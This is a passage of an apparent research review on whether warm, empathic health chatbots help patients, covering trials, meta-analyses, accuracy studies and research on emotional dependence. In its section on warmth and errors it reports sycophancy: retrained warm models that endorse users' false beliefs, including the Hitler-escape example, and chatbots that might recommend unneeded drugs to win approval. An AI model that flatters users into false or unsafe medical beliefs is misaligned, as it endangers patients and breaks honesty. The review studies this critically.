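Safety was the other main purpose of the trial. Software screened everything users typed. If a message suggested self-harm or harm to others, the software offered helplines instead of passing the message to the language model. The model had instructions not to diagnose or give medical advice. The researchers read all 2,207 generated replies afterwards and found no breach of these rules, but they judged four replies undesirable. There were no serious adverse events. Three of the undesirable replies were in Spanish, to someone who had typed a Spanish word. The fourth went to a user who had written only that they felt hungover. It was warm but guessed at how the person felt, suggesting that drinking too much "can mean having a good time and creating memories".

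Woebot Health paid for the trial and employed everyone who wrote the paper. Campellone and colleagues did not measure changes in symptoms, so we could not have concluded anything about recovery even from a large difference in bond.

### Adding empathy to the same chatbot

An experiment can isolate empathy more precisely by giving everyone the same advice and changing only the sentences around it. *Effectiveness of Communication Competence in AI Conversational Agents for Health* (Qin, Nan and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2018 experiment by Liu and Sundar that came close to this. One version of their chatbot gave only advice. The others began each reply by expressing sympathy, acknowledging the user's situation, or expressing an understanding of the user's feelings. People found the empathic versions more supportive. However, they were reading prepared conversations, not discussing their own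 health, so the experiment measured readers' impressions.

Qin and colleagues collected 31 experiments that changed how a health chatbot communicated, and pooled the results of 25 of them, which had 4,525 participants in total. They studied what they call communication competence, which covers 11 techniques, including jokes, small talk and referring back to what the user said earlier. Empathic replies were the most common technique, appearing in 18 studies.

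| Outcome | Standardised mean difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Opinion of the chatbot | 0.45 (0.24 to 0.66) |
| Psychological outcomes | 0.49 (0.19 to 0.78) |
| Use of the chatbot | 0.11 (−0.05 to 0.26) |
| Health outcomes | 0.18 (−0.13 to 0.50) |

The result for psychological outcomes is weaker evidence that empathy helps than it appears, because the category combines different kinds of outcome. Some studies measured stress or mood, while others measured whether people felt supported or felt that the chatbot had validated their emotions, which is very close to measuring perceived empathy again. An average effect of 0.49 across these outcomes doesn't mean that depression fell by half a standard deviation. The effect was also smaller in more recent studies, perhaps because the novelty had worn off, and only one of the 25 experiments had a low risk of bias.

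The 0.18 effect on health outcomes comes from just three studies. Removing one of them raises the effect to 0.44, and removing another lowers it to zero. Neither of those two studies tested empathic replies. Albers and colleagues varied how far the chatbot tailored its persuasive messages to the user, while Lee and colleagues varied small talk and how much the chatbot said about itself. Across the wider review, the health outcomes were mostly intentions, such as planning to get vaccinated or cook a recommended recipe. So we can conclude almost nothing from the 0.18 about whether empathy improves health.

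Empathic techniques don't always make a chatbot seem more empathic. Qin and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment by He and colleagues in which a chatbot for smokers used reflective listening, compassion and open questions. Its users found it no more empathic, reported no stronger alliance with it and were no more motivated to quit than users of a version without these techniques.

Two more recent experiments did change people's impressions. *Does AI communication strategy matter for health persuasion?* compared empathetic, authoritative and objective AI health educators. People rated their relationship with the empathetic educator 0.68 standard deviations higher than with the authoritative one and 0.63 higher than with the objective one. Concern about health did not differ between the groups afterwards. Confidence in managing health was slightly higher in the empathetic group, but it rose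 by similar amounts in all three groups, so part of that difference may have existed at the start.

PsyPost's *Psychologists pinpoint the conversational mechanisms that help humans bond with AI* describes an experiment comparing a warm chatbot, a factual one and one with its default settings. People felt a greater sense of belonging after talking to the warm one, which is itself a benefit for someone who is lonely. But a feeling reported straight after a conversation may fade by the next morning, and it doesn't show recovery from depression.

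### Who benefits more

If feeling understood causes the improvement, people with few others to turn to might benefit most. Shoshani and colleagues registered a prediction of this kind and tested it in their July 2026 paper on attachment, loneliness and social support. Anxiously attached people worry about rejection and want reassurance, while avoidantly attached people are uncomfortable depending on others.

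The paper's 977 students are almost certainly among the main trial's 995, because the paper has the same registration and ethics approval numbers as the main trial, and the registration lists a single enrolment of 995. The paper doesn't explain the missing 18. Its results are therefore further analysis of the main trial, not independent confirmation of it.

The table shows how much more Kai reduced anxiety than the waiting list did, in points on the GAD-7.

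| Trait | Students low on the trait | Students high on the trait |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 1.14 | 2.92 |
| Anxious attachment | 1.55 | 2.60 |
| Avoidant attachment | 1.99 | 2.41 |
| Perceived social support | 2.65 | 2.11 |

All four results are in the direction Shoshani and colleagues predicted, but they are not equally convincing. The team tested four traits against five outcomes, so about one of the 20 tests should look significant by chance. The results for loneliness and anxious attachment would pass the 0.01 threshold the team used for its main comparisons, but those for avoidant attachment (p = 0.04) and social support (p = 0.02) would not. Lonelier students also improved more on depression and wellbeing.

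These findings are consistent with the idea that empathy matters, but other explanations fit them equally well. Lonelier students also got more relief from anxiety in group therapy, so the pattern isn't specific to a chatbot. Lonelier students may also have used Kai more because they had more free evenings. Shoshani and colleagues found that the number of messages statistically accounted for the whole link between these traits and the fall in anxiety. An increase of about 100 messages was associated with a final anxiety score roughly one point lower. The researchers call this analysis exploratory because they had not planned it in advance. It also shares a weakness with the alliance analysis, because students who found Kai helpful had a reason to keep writing.

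The paper doesn't test whether lonely students found Kai more empathic than other students did, so it can show who benefited more but not whether empathy was the reason.

### First impressions at Spring Health

Graupensperger, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, asked users more directly what had helped. The researchers work for Spring Health, which is developing the chatbot. For two weeks, 125 American adults with at least mild symptoms used an early version, and the company paid them $50 a week if they spent an hour on it. Participants described emotional validation, setting goals and feeling that the chatbot was in tune with them. They also complained of repetitive and impersonal replies.

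Depression and anxiety each fell by about 0.32 standard deviations, but the study had no control group. The analysis included only people who scored above a minimum at the start, so part of the fall was probably the usual drift of high scores towards the average. The same drift could explain why people with the worst symptoms seemed to improve most. Participants' accounts are useful for deciding what to test next, but people can't know how they would have felt after two weeks with a less validating chatbot.

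When they first used the chatbot, participants in the pilot rated how well it understood them. This was before most of any symptom change had occurred, and Graupensperger and colleagues planned to compare the ratings with later improvement. This timing is better than in the trial of Kai, but hopeful participants might both rate the chatbot higher and improve more, which would produce a correlation even if feeling understood had no effect.

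### A trial that could settle the question

A better trial would give patients with depression the same exercises and advice, and randomly vary only the empathic language. The plain version should be polite, so that the trial doesn't compare warmth with rudeness. It should also be about as long as the warm version, perhaps with neutral sentences in place of the sympathetic ones. Reviewers would need to check that the advice was the same, since telling a language model to be warmer may also change its accuracy. Both versions would handle emergencies the same way.

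After a few days, patients would rate empathy and alliance and complete a symptom questionnaire. The researchers would then follow everyone for at least six months, including those who stopped using the chatbot, and measure depression and everyday functioning. If the warm version produced better results, its style would have caused the difference. Showing that perceived empathy explained the effect would still require a mediation analysis, because kind language might instead work by keeping people in the programme long enough to do the exercises. A health service choosing between the two versions would need to know which worked better more than it would need to know why.

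The main obstacle is size. For an 80% chance of detecting a standardised difference *d* at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about this many people:

n = 15.7 ÷ d²

The November 2026 meta-analysis estimated the total effect of generative chatbots on depression at 0.21. If empathy accounted for half of that, a trial would need more than 1,400 people in each group to detect the difference of about 0.105. The Woebot trial had about 80 in each group, enough to reliably detect only a difference of 0.44 or more, which is twice the estimated effect of the entire treatment.

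## Warmth, factual errors and misplaced trust

Researchers who compare a warm chatbot with a plain one also need to check whether both give equally accurate advice. People who want to be kind often soften unwelcome facts, and language models may learn to do the same from what people write. Suppose a patient tells a chatbot, "I stopped my blood pressure tablets and I feel great, so I don't think I ever needed them." Congratulating the patient would sound warmer than explaining that high blood pressure usually causes no symptoms, but it would leave them at greater risk of a stroke.

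Two links must hold for warmth to mislead patients in this way. Warm chatbots must make more errors, and patients must fail to catch them, perhaps because they check a friendly source less. The two multiply:

wrong answers followed = wrong answers given × share of wrong answers that users follow

If a plain chatbot gets 20 of 100 questions wrong and its users follow half of the wrong answers, they follow 10. If a warm version gets 28 wrong and its users are less careful, following 60% of the wrong answers, they follow about 17. If they were as careful as the plain chatbot's users, they would still follow 14. So the extra errors would do some damage even if warmth had no effect on how carefully users check answers, because users miss many errors.

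### Five models retrained to sound warmer

The main evidence for the first link comes from the Oxford Internet Institute. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and instructed GPT-4o to rewrite each of the chatbot's replies in a warmer style without changing the content. They then used the warmer replies to retrain five language models: two sizes of Llama, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b and GPT-4o. Human raters confirmed that the retrained models sounded warmer.

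The researchers tested each model on trivia, common misconceptions, disinformation and medicine, both before and after retraining. The medical questions came from MedQA, a collection of exam questions. The researchers reworded them to sound like questions from a chatbot user, changing openings such as "A 15-year-old boy presents with" to ones about the user's brother. The models answered in their own words, GPT-4o marked the answers, and people checked a sample of its marking.

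The warm models gave more wrong answers on all four tests, with increases of 8.6 percentage points for medicine, 8.4 for misconceptions, 5.4 for disinformation and 4.9 for trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points after adjusting for the model and the test. The paper's abstract and the University of Oxford's press release, *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes*, give a range of 10 to 30 points. None of the four averages reaches 10, so that range presumably describes particular models or kinds of message.

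In an example from the press release, the models were asked whether Hitler escaped to Argentina in 1945. An original model replied that he had killed himself in his Berlin bunker. The warm version introduced the question as an "intriguing piece of history", said that many people believe he escaped, and claimed that declassified documents supported the idea.

Ibrahim and colleagues also added a sentence or two to each question, such as a wrong guess at the answer or a remark that the user was feeling down. The table shows how many more errors the warm models made than the originals in each case.

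| What the user added to the question | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the chatbot or deference to it | 5.2 |
| Any emotion (sadness, anger or happiness) | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Sadness had the largest effect of any emotion, while anger and happiness made no clear difference. This is worrying for health chatbots because people who ask about an illness are often sad.

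Both versions of the models made more errors when the user stated a false belief, but the increase was larger for the warm versions, which is the evidence of sycophancy. In the same analysis, the warm models' error rate was 6.8 points higher even when the user expressed no belief or emotion, so the false belief accounts for only about 4 points of the 11-point gap.

The warm models did about as well as the originals on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge and a set of maths problems, except that the smaller Llama lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. They also refused harmful requests about as often. A company that ran only these familiar tests before releasing a friendlier chatbot might miss the problem.

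### The cold control

Retraining can make a model less accurate whatever the style of the new text. To check for this, Ibrahim and colleagues had the same replies rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and unemotional) and used them to retrain three of the five models. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The cold models were consistently more accurate than the warm ones, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of comparisons.

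The warm and cold replies were rewritten from the same conversations, so neither the conversations nor the rewriting can explain why the warm models did worse than the cold ones. But the control can't show how much of the difference is due to warmth, because the cold models' directness may itself improve accuracy. If retraining lowered every model's accuracy by seven points and a direct style raised it by seven, the cold models would show no change and the warm ones would score seven points lower, even though warmth had no effect. The two effects are unlikely to cancel out in all three models, but ruling this out requires a third version of each, retrained without any change of tone.

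Length doesn't explain most of the extra errors either. The warm replies were shorter than the originals (an average of 734 characters, compared with 877), and shorter replies contained more errors, but adjusting for length reduced the gap in error rates only from 7.4 points to 7.0.

### The same conversations without added warmth

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, supplied the missing version. They used 15,870 conversations from the same public collection to retrain three small models, each in three ways. One version of each model learned from ChatGPT's original replies, a second from warm rewrites, and a third from rewrites whose tone depended on the topic, such as professional for medicine and warm for emotional support.

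The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Medical-o1 is a set of medical reasoning problems that the models answered in their own words, while the MedQA questions here were multiple-choice.

| Test and model | Before retraining | Original replies | Warm replies | Tone matched to topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA, Llama | 59 | 57 | 56 | 61 |
| MedQA, Qwen | 66 | 63 | 62 | 61 |
| MedQA, DeepSeek | 68 | 58 | 59 | 58 |
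| Medical-o1, Llama | 43 | 42 | 41 | 43 |
| Medical-o1, Qwen | 49 | 37 | 35 | 39 |
| Medical-o1, DeepSeek | 47 | 37 | 37 | 36 |
| Misconceptions, Llama | 74 | 65 | 65 | 68 |
| Misconceptions, Qwen | 82 | 73 | 76 | 75 |
| Misconceptions, DeepSeek | 73 | 70 | 71 | 71 |

DeepSeek's warm version scored nine points lower on MedQA than the model had before retraining. Without the control, we might blame warmth for all nine. But the version that learned from the original replies lost ten:

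change with warm replies = change from retraining + change from warmth

−9 = −10 + 1

For Llama and Qwen, the same calculation puts the harm from warmth at one percentage point, or five of the 500 questions. Across all nine rows of the table, the average difference between the warm replies and the originals is zero.

Shi and colleagues attribute the losses to distribution shift: a model trained on long, casual conversations can get worse at other tasks, such as answering a single exam question. To test this, they built a smaller training set of 4,803 examples that resembled the tests, again with either uniform warmth or a matched tone. Most of the losses shrank or disappeared. However, they didn't include a version with the tone unchanged this time, so the experiment can't separate the effect of tone from that of better training material.

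Matching the tone to the topic had mixed results. It made the models more honest than uniform warmth did on a test of whether they contradict their own beliefs under pressure (42% against 27% for Llama, 51% against 22% for Qwen, and 62% against 55% for DeepSeek). Both versions were trained on the same questions, so these differences are evidence that warmth can do harm. But using a professional tone for medical questions didn't protect accuracy on MedQA, where the matched tone scored lower than uniform warmth in all three models (55% against 59% for Llama, 64% against 68% for Qwen, and 64% against 66% for DeepSeek).

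### Whether both findings can be true

The two papers' measurements are compatible because the experiments differ in several ways, but their headline claims conflict. According to Oxford's press release, warmth itself is the cause, while Shi and colleagues write that it "is not the root cause".

Shi and colleagues retrained their models on about ten times as many conversations, which probably changed the models' existing abilities more. They also used only models with seven or eight billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The only model in both papers is the smaller Llama, and Ibrahim and colleagues did not make a cold version of it. That model was also the only one that lost general knowledge after the warm retraining, which is consistent with broader damage from retraining. In the larger models, the cold control suggests that retraining alone did little harm, so warmth is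 a better explanation for their errors.

The papers also test different kinds of sycophancy. Ibrahim and colleagues used questions that had a right answer, asked by users who believed a wrong one. Shi and colleagues used questions about philosophy, politics and research, where a model could agree with the user without saying anything false. Their models already agreed with the user about 94% to 96% of the time before retraining, which left little room for warmth to increase agreement. Their results therefore provide little evidence about how a warmer chatbot would respond to a patient who is wrong about a medicine.

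Both teams also tried instructing a model to be warm, as many companies do. This involves no retraining, so distribution shift can't explain the results. Ibrahim and colleagues found smaller and less consistent losses of accuracy than with retraining. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, an instruction to talk like the user's closest friend cut Llama's score on Medical-o1 from 43% to 22%. The same instruction raised its maths score from 39% to 65%, so it must have changed more than the model's tone. With GPT-4o-mini, trivia scores fell from 73% to 62%, though strict marking may have penalised some correct answers for unusual wording. An instruction to be warm about feelings and direct about facts avoided the drop in trivia scores.

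Emotional messages can also worsen the performance of a model that has not been made warmer. When Shi and colleagues added sentences expressing emotion to medical reasoning problems, the original Llama's score fell from 43% to 29%. The model sometimes directed the user to crisis services instead of answering. The warm version's score fell only from 53% to 49%.

Together, the experiments make it likely that warmth causes some errors, especially when a user is sad or mistaken, but they don't show that accuracy falls by a fixed amount whenever a chatbot is warmer. They also leave out the strongest current models. The GPT-4o that Ibrahim and colleagues retrained dates from August 2024, and a company with more elaborate training methods could reward warmth and accuracy together. It would need to test whether this worked with worried and mistaken users, as well as with exam questions.

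### Whether people check a warm chatbot less

The second link concerns users. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, asked 199 people six multiple-choice general-knowledge questions, such as which animals other than primates first recognised themselves in a mirror. A chatbot suggested an answer to each, and half of its answers were deliberately wrong. Some participants used a neutral chatbot, while others used a warm one that gave the same answers but added emojis, emotional language and the opening "Amazing question!" Everyone could search the web, and a browser extension recorded the addresses they visited.

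Warmth had no detectable effect on whether people checked the chatbot's answers. Users of the warm and neutral chatbots were about equally likely to ask the chatbot a further question, consult another AI or visit an ordinary website. Checking was mostly a personal habit, with 82 people visiting websites for all six questions and 63 for none. People who generally trusted chatbots visited fewer websites.

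But people agreed with the warm chatbot more often when it was wrong. The odds of agreement were about twice as high as with the neutral one:

odds ratio = e^0.72 ≈ 2.1 (95% confidence interval about 1.1 to 3.9)

For someone with a 40% chance of accepting a wrong answer from the neutral chatbot, this would mean a 58% chance with the warm one. The result is only just significant (p = 0.03) and comes from one of several analyses. Agreement with correct answers rose by nearly as much (p = 0.06), so warmth may make people more likely to agree with the chatbot whether or not it is right.

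Surprisingly, the warm chatbot's users did not score significantly lower on the questions it got wrong. This may be because each question had four options, so people who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose another wrong one. A real difference may also have gone undetected by chance, since the estimate pointed towards lower accuracy.

The same team found something different in *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), where people had to choose between an AI and experts. The 407 British participants read about a fictional city that faced flooding. Experts recommended setting money aside for the risks, and a chatbot argued that the experts had exaggerated them. The chatbot was warm with some participants, explained its arguments through the job or hobbies of others, and did both or neither with the rest.

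The plain chatbot was the most persuasive. Warmth alone and personalisation alone each reduced the chatbot's influence by about seven points on a 100-point scale of confidence in the experts. A chatbot with both was about as persuasive as the plain one. Neither warmth nor personalisation detectably changed participants' trust in the chatbot or their decisions. With each chatbot, including the plain one, between 54% and 60% of the participants who had first approved the experts' budget rejected it after the conversation.

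Trust can also depend on the kind of empathy. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) had 115 people, mostly students, chat with versions of Google's Gemini 2.0 about biology, history, healthy living or relationships. For about half the participants, the researchers varied the chatbot's warmth and competence. For the rest, they varied how well it seemed to understand the user's state of mind (cognitive empathy) and how much it seemed to share the user's feelings (affective empathy).

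| What the chatbot showed more of | Rise in trust from lowest to highest level (7-point scale) |
|---|---|
| Competence | 2.3 |
| Warmth | 0.6 |
| Cognitive empathy | 0.5 |
| Affective empathy | No detectable effect |

Warmth raised trust about a quarter as much as competence did. This is only partly reassuring, because a chatbot can sound competent when it is wrong. Kadambi and colleagues measured how much trust people reported, but did not record whether those people checked anything.

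None of these three experiments involved patients with a medical decision to make, and the two by Yazan and colleagues used emojis and praise, which are a poor imitation of clinical empathy. Someone who has just described a frightening symptom may respond quite differently to a reply that acknowledges the fear. The neutral chatbots were also fairly warm. In the first experiment, participants rated the neutral one 4.8 out of 7 for warmth and the warm one 5.7.

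One study of health advice suggests that a familiar manner can reduce scrutiny. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) tested chatbots with different social styles on ASHAs, community health workers in India. Affinity with a chatbot seemed to make it harder for the workers to distinguish talking to a peer from checking a fact, while an authoritative tone interrupted their routine and made them think. Familiarity differs somewhat from empathy, but a chatbot that behaves like a close friend is meant to convey both.

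### Following inaccurate medical answers

People often accept wrong medical answers even from chatbots without added warmth. In the study of ASHAs, the workers followed 84.7% of the chatbots' correct advice and 58.7% of the incorrect advice in cases that should have been fairly clear. Workers with more education and experience seemed less likely to follow the incorrect advice.

People without medical training may find it harder still. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues collected 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer the public, and had a language model answer them too. Four physicians rated 56% of the model's answers as high accuracy and 44% as low accuracy. The researchers then showed a selection of these answers, along with doctors' answers, to 300 members of the public in three experiments. *NEJM AI*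 published the study in 2025 as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*.

One person on HealthTap asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix air trapped under the skin. The doctor answered no, because the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which needs a drainage tube. The model's answer was that the surgery might help but wasn't guaranteed to. A reader who doesn't know the cause has little reason to doubt the model's answer, and its cautious wording may even make it sound more responsible.

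In the first experiment, participants tried to tell whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right about half the time, no better than guessing, but were just as confident when wrong. In the second, participants who didn't know the source rated the accurate AI answers as more valid, trustworthy and complete than the doctors'. They rated the inaccurate AI answers about as highly as the doctors'. They also reported a strong tendency to follow the inaccurate advice, including potentially harmful advice, and to seek medical care they didn't need.

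Warmth probably doesn't explain this. The doctors' and the model's answers did not differ significantly in length, averaging about 40 to 47 words, or in how positive their language was. Participants did find the model's answers easier to understand, which may have made them more believable.

The study may exaggerate the danger. It counted an answer as inaccurate if most of the physicians had marked it "maybe", so some of these answers were doubtful rather than plainly wrong. Some of the doctors' published answers were also abrupt and full of spelling mistakes, which made them easy to match. Another limitation is that participants were judging answers to other people's questions. They might have been more careful about their own health, or more anxious to believe good news.

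Being able to look things up may not solve the problem. Yazan and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people could consult other sources while answering medical questions. Those who also had help from an AI checked less and got fewer answers right than those who didn't.

Patients can also reject correct advice because it is unwelcome. *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026) asked people in Indian cities to judge conversations with a medical chatbot. Many expected a consultation to end with treatment and saw advice to rest as a failure to help. One participant asked why anyone would miss work to see a doctor who didn't prescribe a tablet. A chatbot trained on the approval of users like these could learn to recommend drugs that people don't need. It could do this in any tone, so making it less warm would not necessarily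 make it less sycophantic.

### From a wrong answer to an injury

The best available figures for the two links come from unrelated studies, but combining them gives a rough idea of what might be at stake. Warm retraining added 8.6 errors per 100 medical questions, and the ASHAs followed 58.7% of incorrect advice:

8.6 × 0.587 ≈ 5 more wrong answers followed per 100 questions

This calculation assumes that Indian health workers using one chatbot behave like patients using another, and that exam questions are as difficult as the ones patients ask. It also leaves out what happens after a wrong answer. A pharmacist may notice the mistake, the symptom may go away, or the advice may be harmless, but one wrong answer about chest pain could kill someone.

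No trial appears to have followed every step from a chatbot's warmth to its errors, the patient's decision and a resulting injury. Lawsuits over medical advice concern individual cases. Even a clear injury would not show that the same chatbot with a plainer manner would have answered correctly, or that the patient would have ignored the wrong advice.

Researchers can't ethically let patients act on advice known to be dangerous, but they could study what patients plan to do. Patients waiting for an appointment could ask a warm or a plain version of the same chatbot their own questions, then write down their plans. A clinician would correct any errors before the patients left, as the physicians did in the Boston study of AMIE. The main result would be the share of patients who had planned to follow a wrong answer. The trial would need about 1,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance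 of detecting a rise from 10% to 14%, as in the example at the start of this section.

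## Emotional dependence and injuries in everyday use

Emotional dependence is attachment to a chatbot, or need for one, that harms the user or displaces other relationships or care. It can develop even if everything the chatbot tells the user is true. It takes weeks or months to develop, whereas wrong advice can injure a patient after a single question. Trials of therapy chatbots are poorly suited to detecting dependence because they are short and staff often supervise them, as the Dartmouth team did with Therabot.

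Everyday use is common and has no such supervision. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 adults chosen to resemble the UK population. A third had used AI for companionship, social contact or emotional support in the past year, and 4% did so every day. Most of these users had used general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT rather than products designed for companionship.

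### Heavy use, attachment and dependence

Someone who practises Spanish with a chatbot for two hours a day is a heavy user, while someone who wishes it goodnight and would miss it is attached. Attachment has become dependence if the person stops answering friends' calls, or cancels therapy because the chatbot is easier to talk to.

| Concept | Typical measure | What a high score leaves open |
|---|---|---|
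| Heavy use | Minutes or messages a day | Whether the time does any harm |
| Attachment | Ratings of sadness when a conversation ends | Whether the chatbot replaces anyone |
| Emotional dependence | Questionnaires on need, craving, withdrawal and neglected duties | Whether a clinician would see a problem |

Heavy use, loneliness and problematic use don't always go together. *Chatbot Companionship* (2024), a survey of people who use companion chatbots, found no significant direct link between session length and loneliness. Scores for problematic use were highest in two groups, which the researchers named "lonely moderate users" and "fulfilled dependent users". So people can score high without using the chatbot especially heavily, and some high scorers seem content.

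The validity of the questionnaires is also uncertain. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) found that researchers usually adapt them from scales for smartphone, internet or social media addiction, or write their own. Some questionnaires don't separate emotional need from practical reliance, so a programmer who can't work without ChatGPT might score as dependent. Nobody has checked the scores against a clinician's assessment.

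### Two randomised trials

The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran the first large experiment, which Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*. For four weeks, 981 people used a chatbot by text, with a neutral voice or with an engaging voice. The researchers also varied whether participants discussed personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. A companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), lists the questionnaires, which measured loneliness on a scale from 1 to 4 and emotional dependence and problematic use on scales from 1 to 5. The team also measured how much participants socialised with other people.

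None of the assigned conditions had a significant effect on any of the four outcomes. The first version of the paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, came out in March 2025 and reported some effects of the conditions, so articles based on it may be out of date. Because every participant had a chatbot, the trial can't show whether using one for a month makes people lonelier than not using one.

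Kirk and colleagues, at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, then ran a larger trial with a stronger manipulation. They used a steering vector, a set of numbers added to a language model's internal calculations to shift its behaviour in one direction. Their vector changed how much the model sought a relationship with the user, through humour, simulated emotion, claims of personal experience and signs of interest in the user. By adding or subtracting different amounts of the vector, they made five versions of the same model, from very warm and sociable to cold and formal.

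The 2,028 adults from the survey talked to one of these versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89% completed the trial. The researchers also randomly assigned them to discuss either emotional topics or British politics. The table shows both effects, in points on scales from 0 to 100.

| Rating | Relationship-seeking versus relationship-avoiding versions | Emotional versus political topics |
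|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 | +0.6 (could be chance) |
| Likeable | +5.4 | +2.1 |
| Helpful | +0.2 (could be chance) | −4.3 |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Reliance on the AI | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Comfort with sharing personal information | +2.5 | +6.7 |

People who had the relationship-seeking versions were also 6 points sadder when conversations ended, the trial's main measure of attachment. Over the month, this sadness increased while the pleasure faded. The relationship-seeking versions were rated 11 points more engaging at first, but only 4 points more by the twentieth conversation. Participants also felt less understood as the weeks passed. Kirk and colleagues compare this to a pattern in addiction research, in which people keep wanting something they like less and less.

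The comparison with addiction overstates the data. Six points out of 100 is a modest difference, and part of it may come from the cold versions, which were probably easier to leave than an ordinary chatbot. Sadness rose mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot, and people can be sorry that something is over without being dependent on it. But the trial does show that a chatbot's manner can cause attachment, which peaked with moderately sociable versions. The typical model released in 2025 already leaned that way, scoring about 0.28 on the team's scale from −1 (coldest) to +1 (warmest).

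The topic of conversation increased reliance about three times as much as the chatbot's manner did. This matters for health services because patients will bring emotional topics to a chatbot however formal its language is. But part of the difference comes from how reliance was measured. The measure included acting on the AI's advice and wanting to discuss problems with it, and a conversation about government policy gives people little advice to act on.

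Four weeks of conversations did not discernibly improve participants' psychological and social health. To judge the effect of repeated use, Kirk and colleagues compared these participants with 1,506 people in a separate trial who had only one conversation. Both groups came from the same pool of volunteers, but this comparison is weaker evidence than those between versions of the chatbot.

### People who choose to use chatbots more

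In the trial by Fang and colleagues, participants who used the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes. Although the trial was randomised, this result is a correlation because participants chose how much extra time to spend with the chatbot. For example, someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have talked to the chatbot every night and been lonelier at the end of the month because of the breakup. Participants who trusted the chatbot more or found it more socially attractive also tended to be more dependent on it, but this is also a correlation because those feelings were not randomly assigned.

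Longer studies can at least show what came first. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who used it intensively at the start tended to continue, and later used it more for companionship and told it more about themselves. About a quarter of the 439 had stopped using it.

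How intensively people used Character.AI at the start did not directly predict their wellbeing a year later, once the researchers had accounted for their earlier wellbeing and their current use. Current use was associated with lower wellbeing. Zhang and colleagues think displacement explains this, meaning that time with the chatbot replaces time with people. They estimate the path in the same way as in the mediation analyses of alliance. A user whose chatbot use was one standard deviation more intensive spent 0.17 standard deviations less time with others in person, and each standard deviation of time in person went with about 0.14 more wellbeing:

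−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

This is a very small effect. According to the abstract, less time with people "mainly" explains the link between chatbot use and wellbeing, but the estimates don't support that. The part of the association that did not run through time with people was −0.06, three times as large as the part that did. It wasn't statistically significant, but that doesn't show it is zero. On these figures, less time with people accounts for about a quarter of the link.

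The direction of cause is also uncertain, because the second survey measured chatbot use, time with people and wellbeing at the same time. People who become depressed may see their friends less and then talk to a chatbot more. A study of 3,843 adolescents by Huang and colleagues, summarised by Diel and colleagues, supports that order of events. Anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression. Chatbot use could also make some lonely people withdraw further, and they would be hard to spot in either study.

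### OpenAI's figures on emotional reliance

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, show signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI's concern is exclusive attachment at the expense of the user's relationships, wellbeing or obligations, which is close to the definition of dependence above. Diel and colleagues put 0.15% of ChatGPT's users at more than a million people.

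OpenAI warns that software that looks for something so rare will produce false alarms. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 users are unhealthily attached. The software finds 80 of them but also wrongly flags one in every thousand of the other 99,900, or about 100 people. The company would report 180 cases, or 0.18%, and more than half would be mistakes. The software would also miss a dependent user whose messages that week showed no sign of attachment.

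Estimates of dependence vary widely with the definition used. Diel and colleagues cite a survey of 1,000 chatbot users in which 76% had light to moderate dependence according to a questionnaire, about 500 times OpenAI's share. OpenAI's figure comes from a search for worrying conversations, while the survey's comes from a scale with a low threshold. Neither is based on clinical diagnosis, and it would be a mistake to quote either as the rate of dependence.

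OpenAI estimates that an October 2025 update to GPT-5 reduced replies that broke its guidelines on emotional reliance by 80%. Under these guidelines, if a user writes that they prefer talking to AI, the model should respond warmly but encourage them to spend time with people. In the company's automated tests, which used deliberately difficult conversations, 97% of the new model's replies met the guidelines, compared with 50% before. Clinicians who judged whether replies about mental health were acceptable agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI measured what ChatGPT wrote and doesn't report whether users then saw more of their friends.

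### A review of 119 papers on harm

Diel and colleagues searched five databases in September 2025, added further searches in November, and included 119 papers on how generative chatbots might harm mental health. The categories below come from their review.

| Subject | Papers | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence on chatbots | 36 | 19 correlational surveys at a single point in time, one longitudinal study, one experiment |
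| Harms in general | 32 | Arguments and commentary |
| Use for mental health support | 29 | 18 tests of chatbots' answers to invented patients or standard questions |
| Loss of mental skills when people delegate thinking | 15 | Interviews, surveys and three experiments |
| Delusions and psychosis | 7 | Six theoretical papers and one test with invented users |

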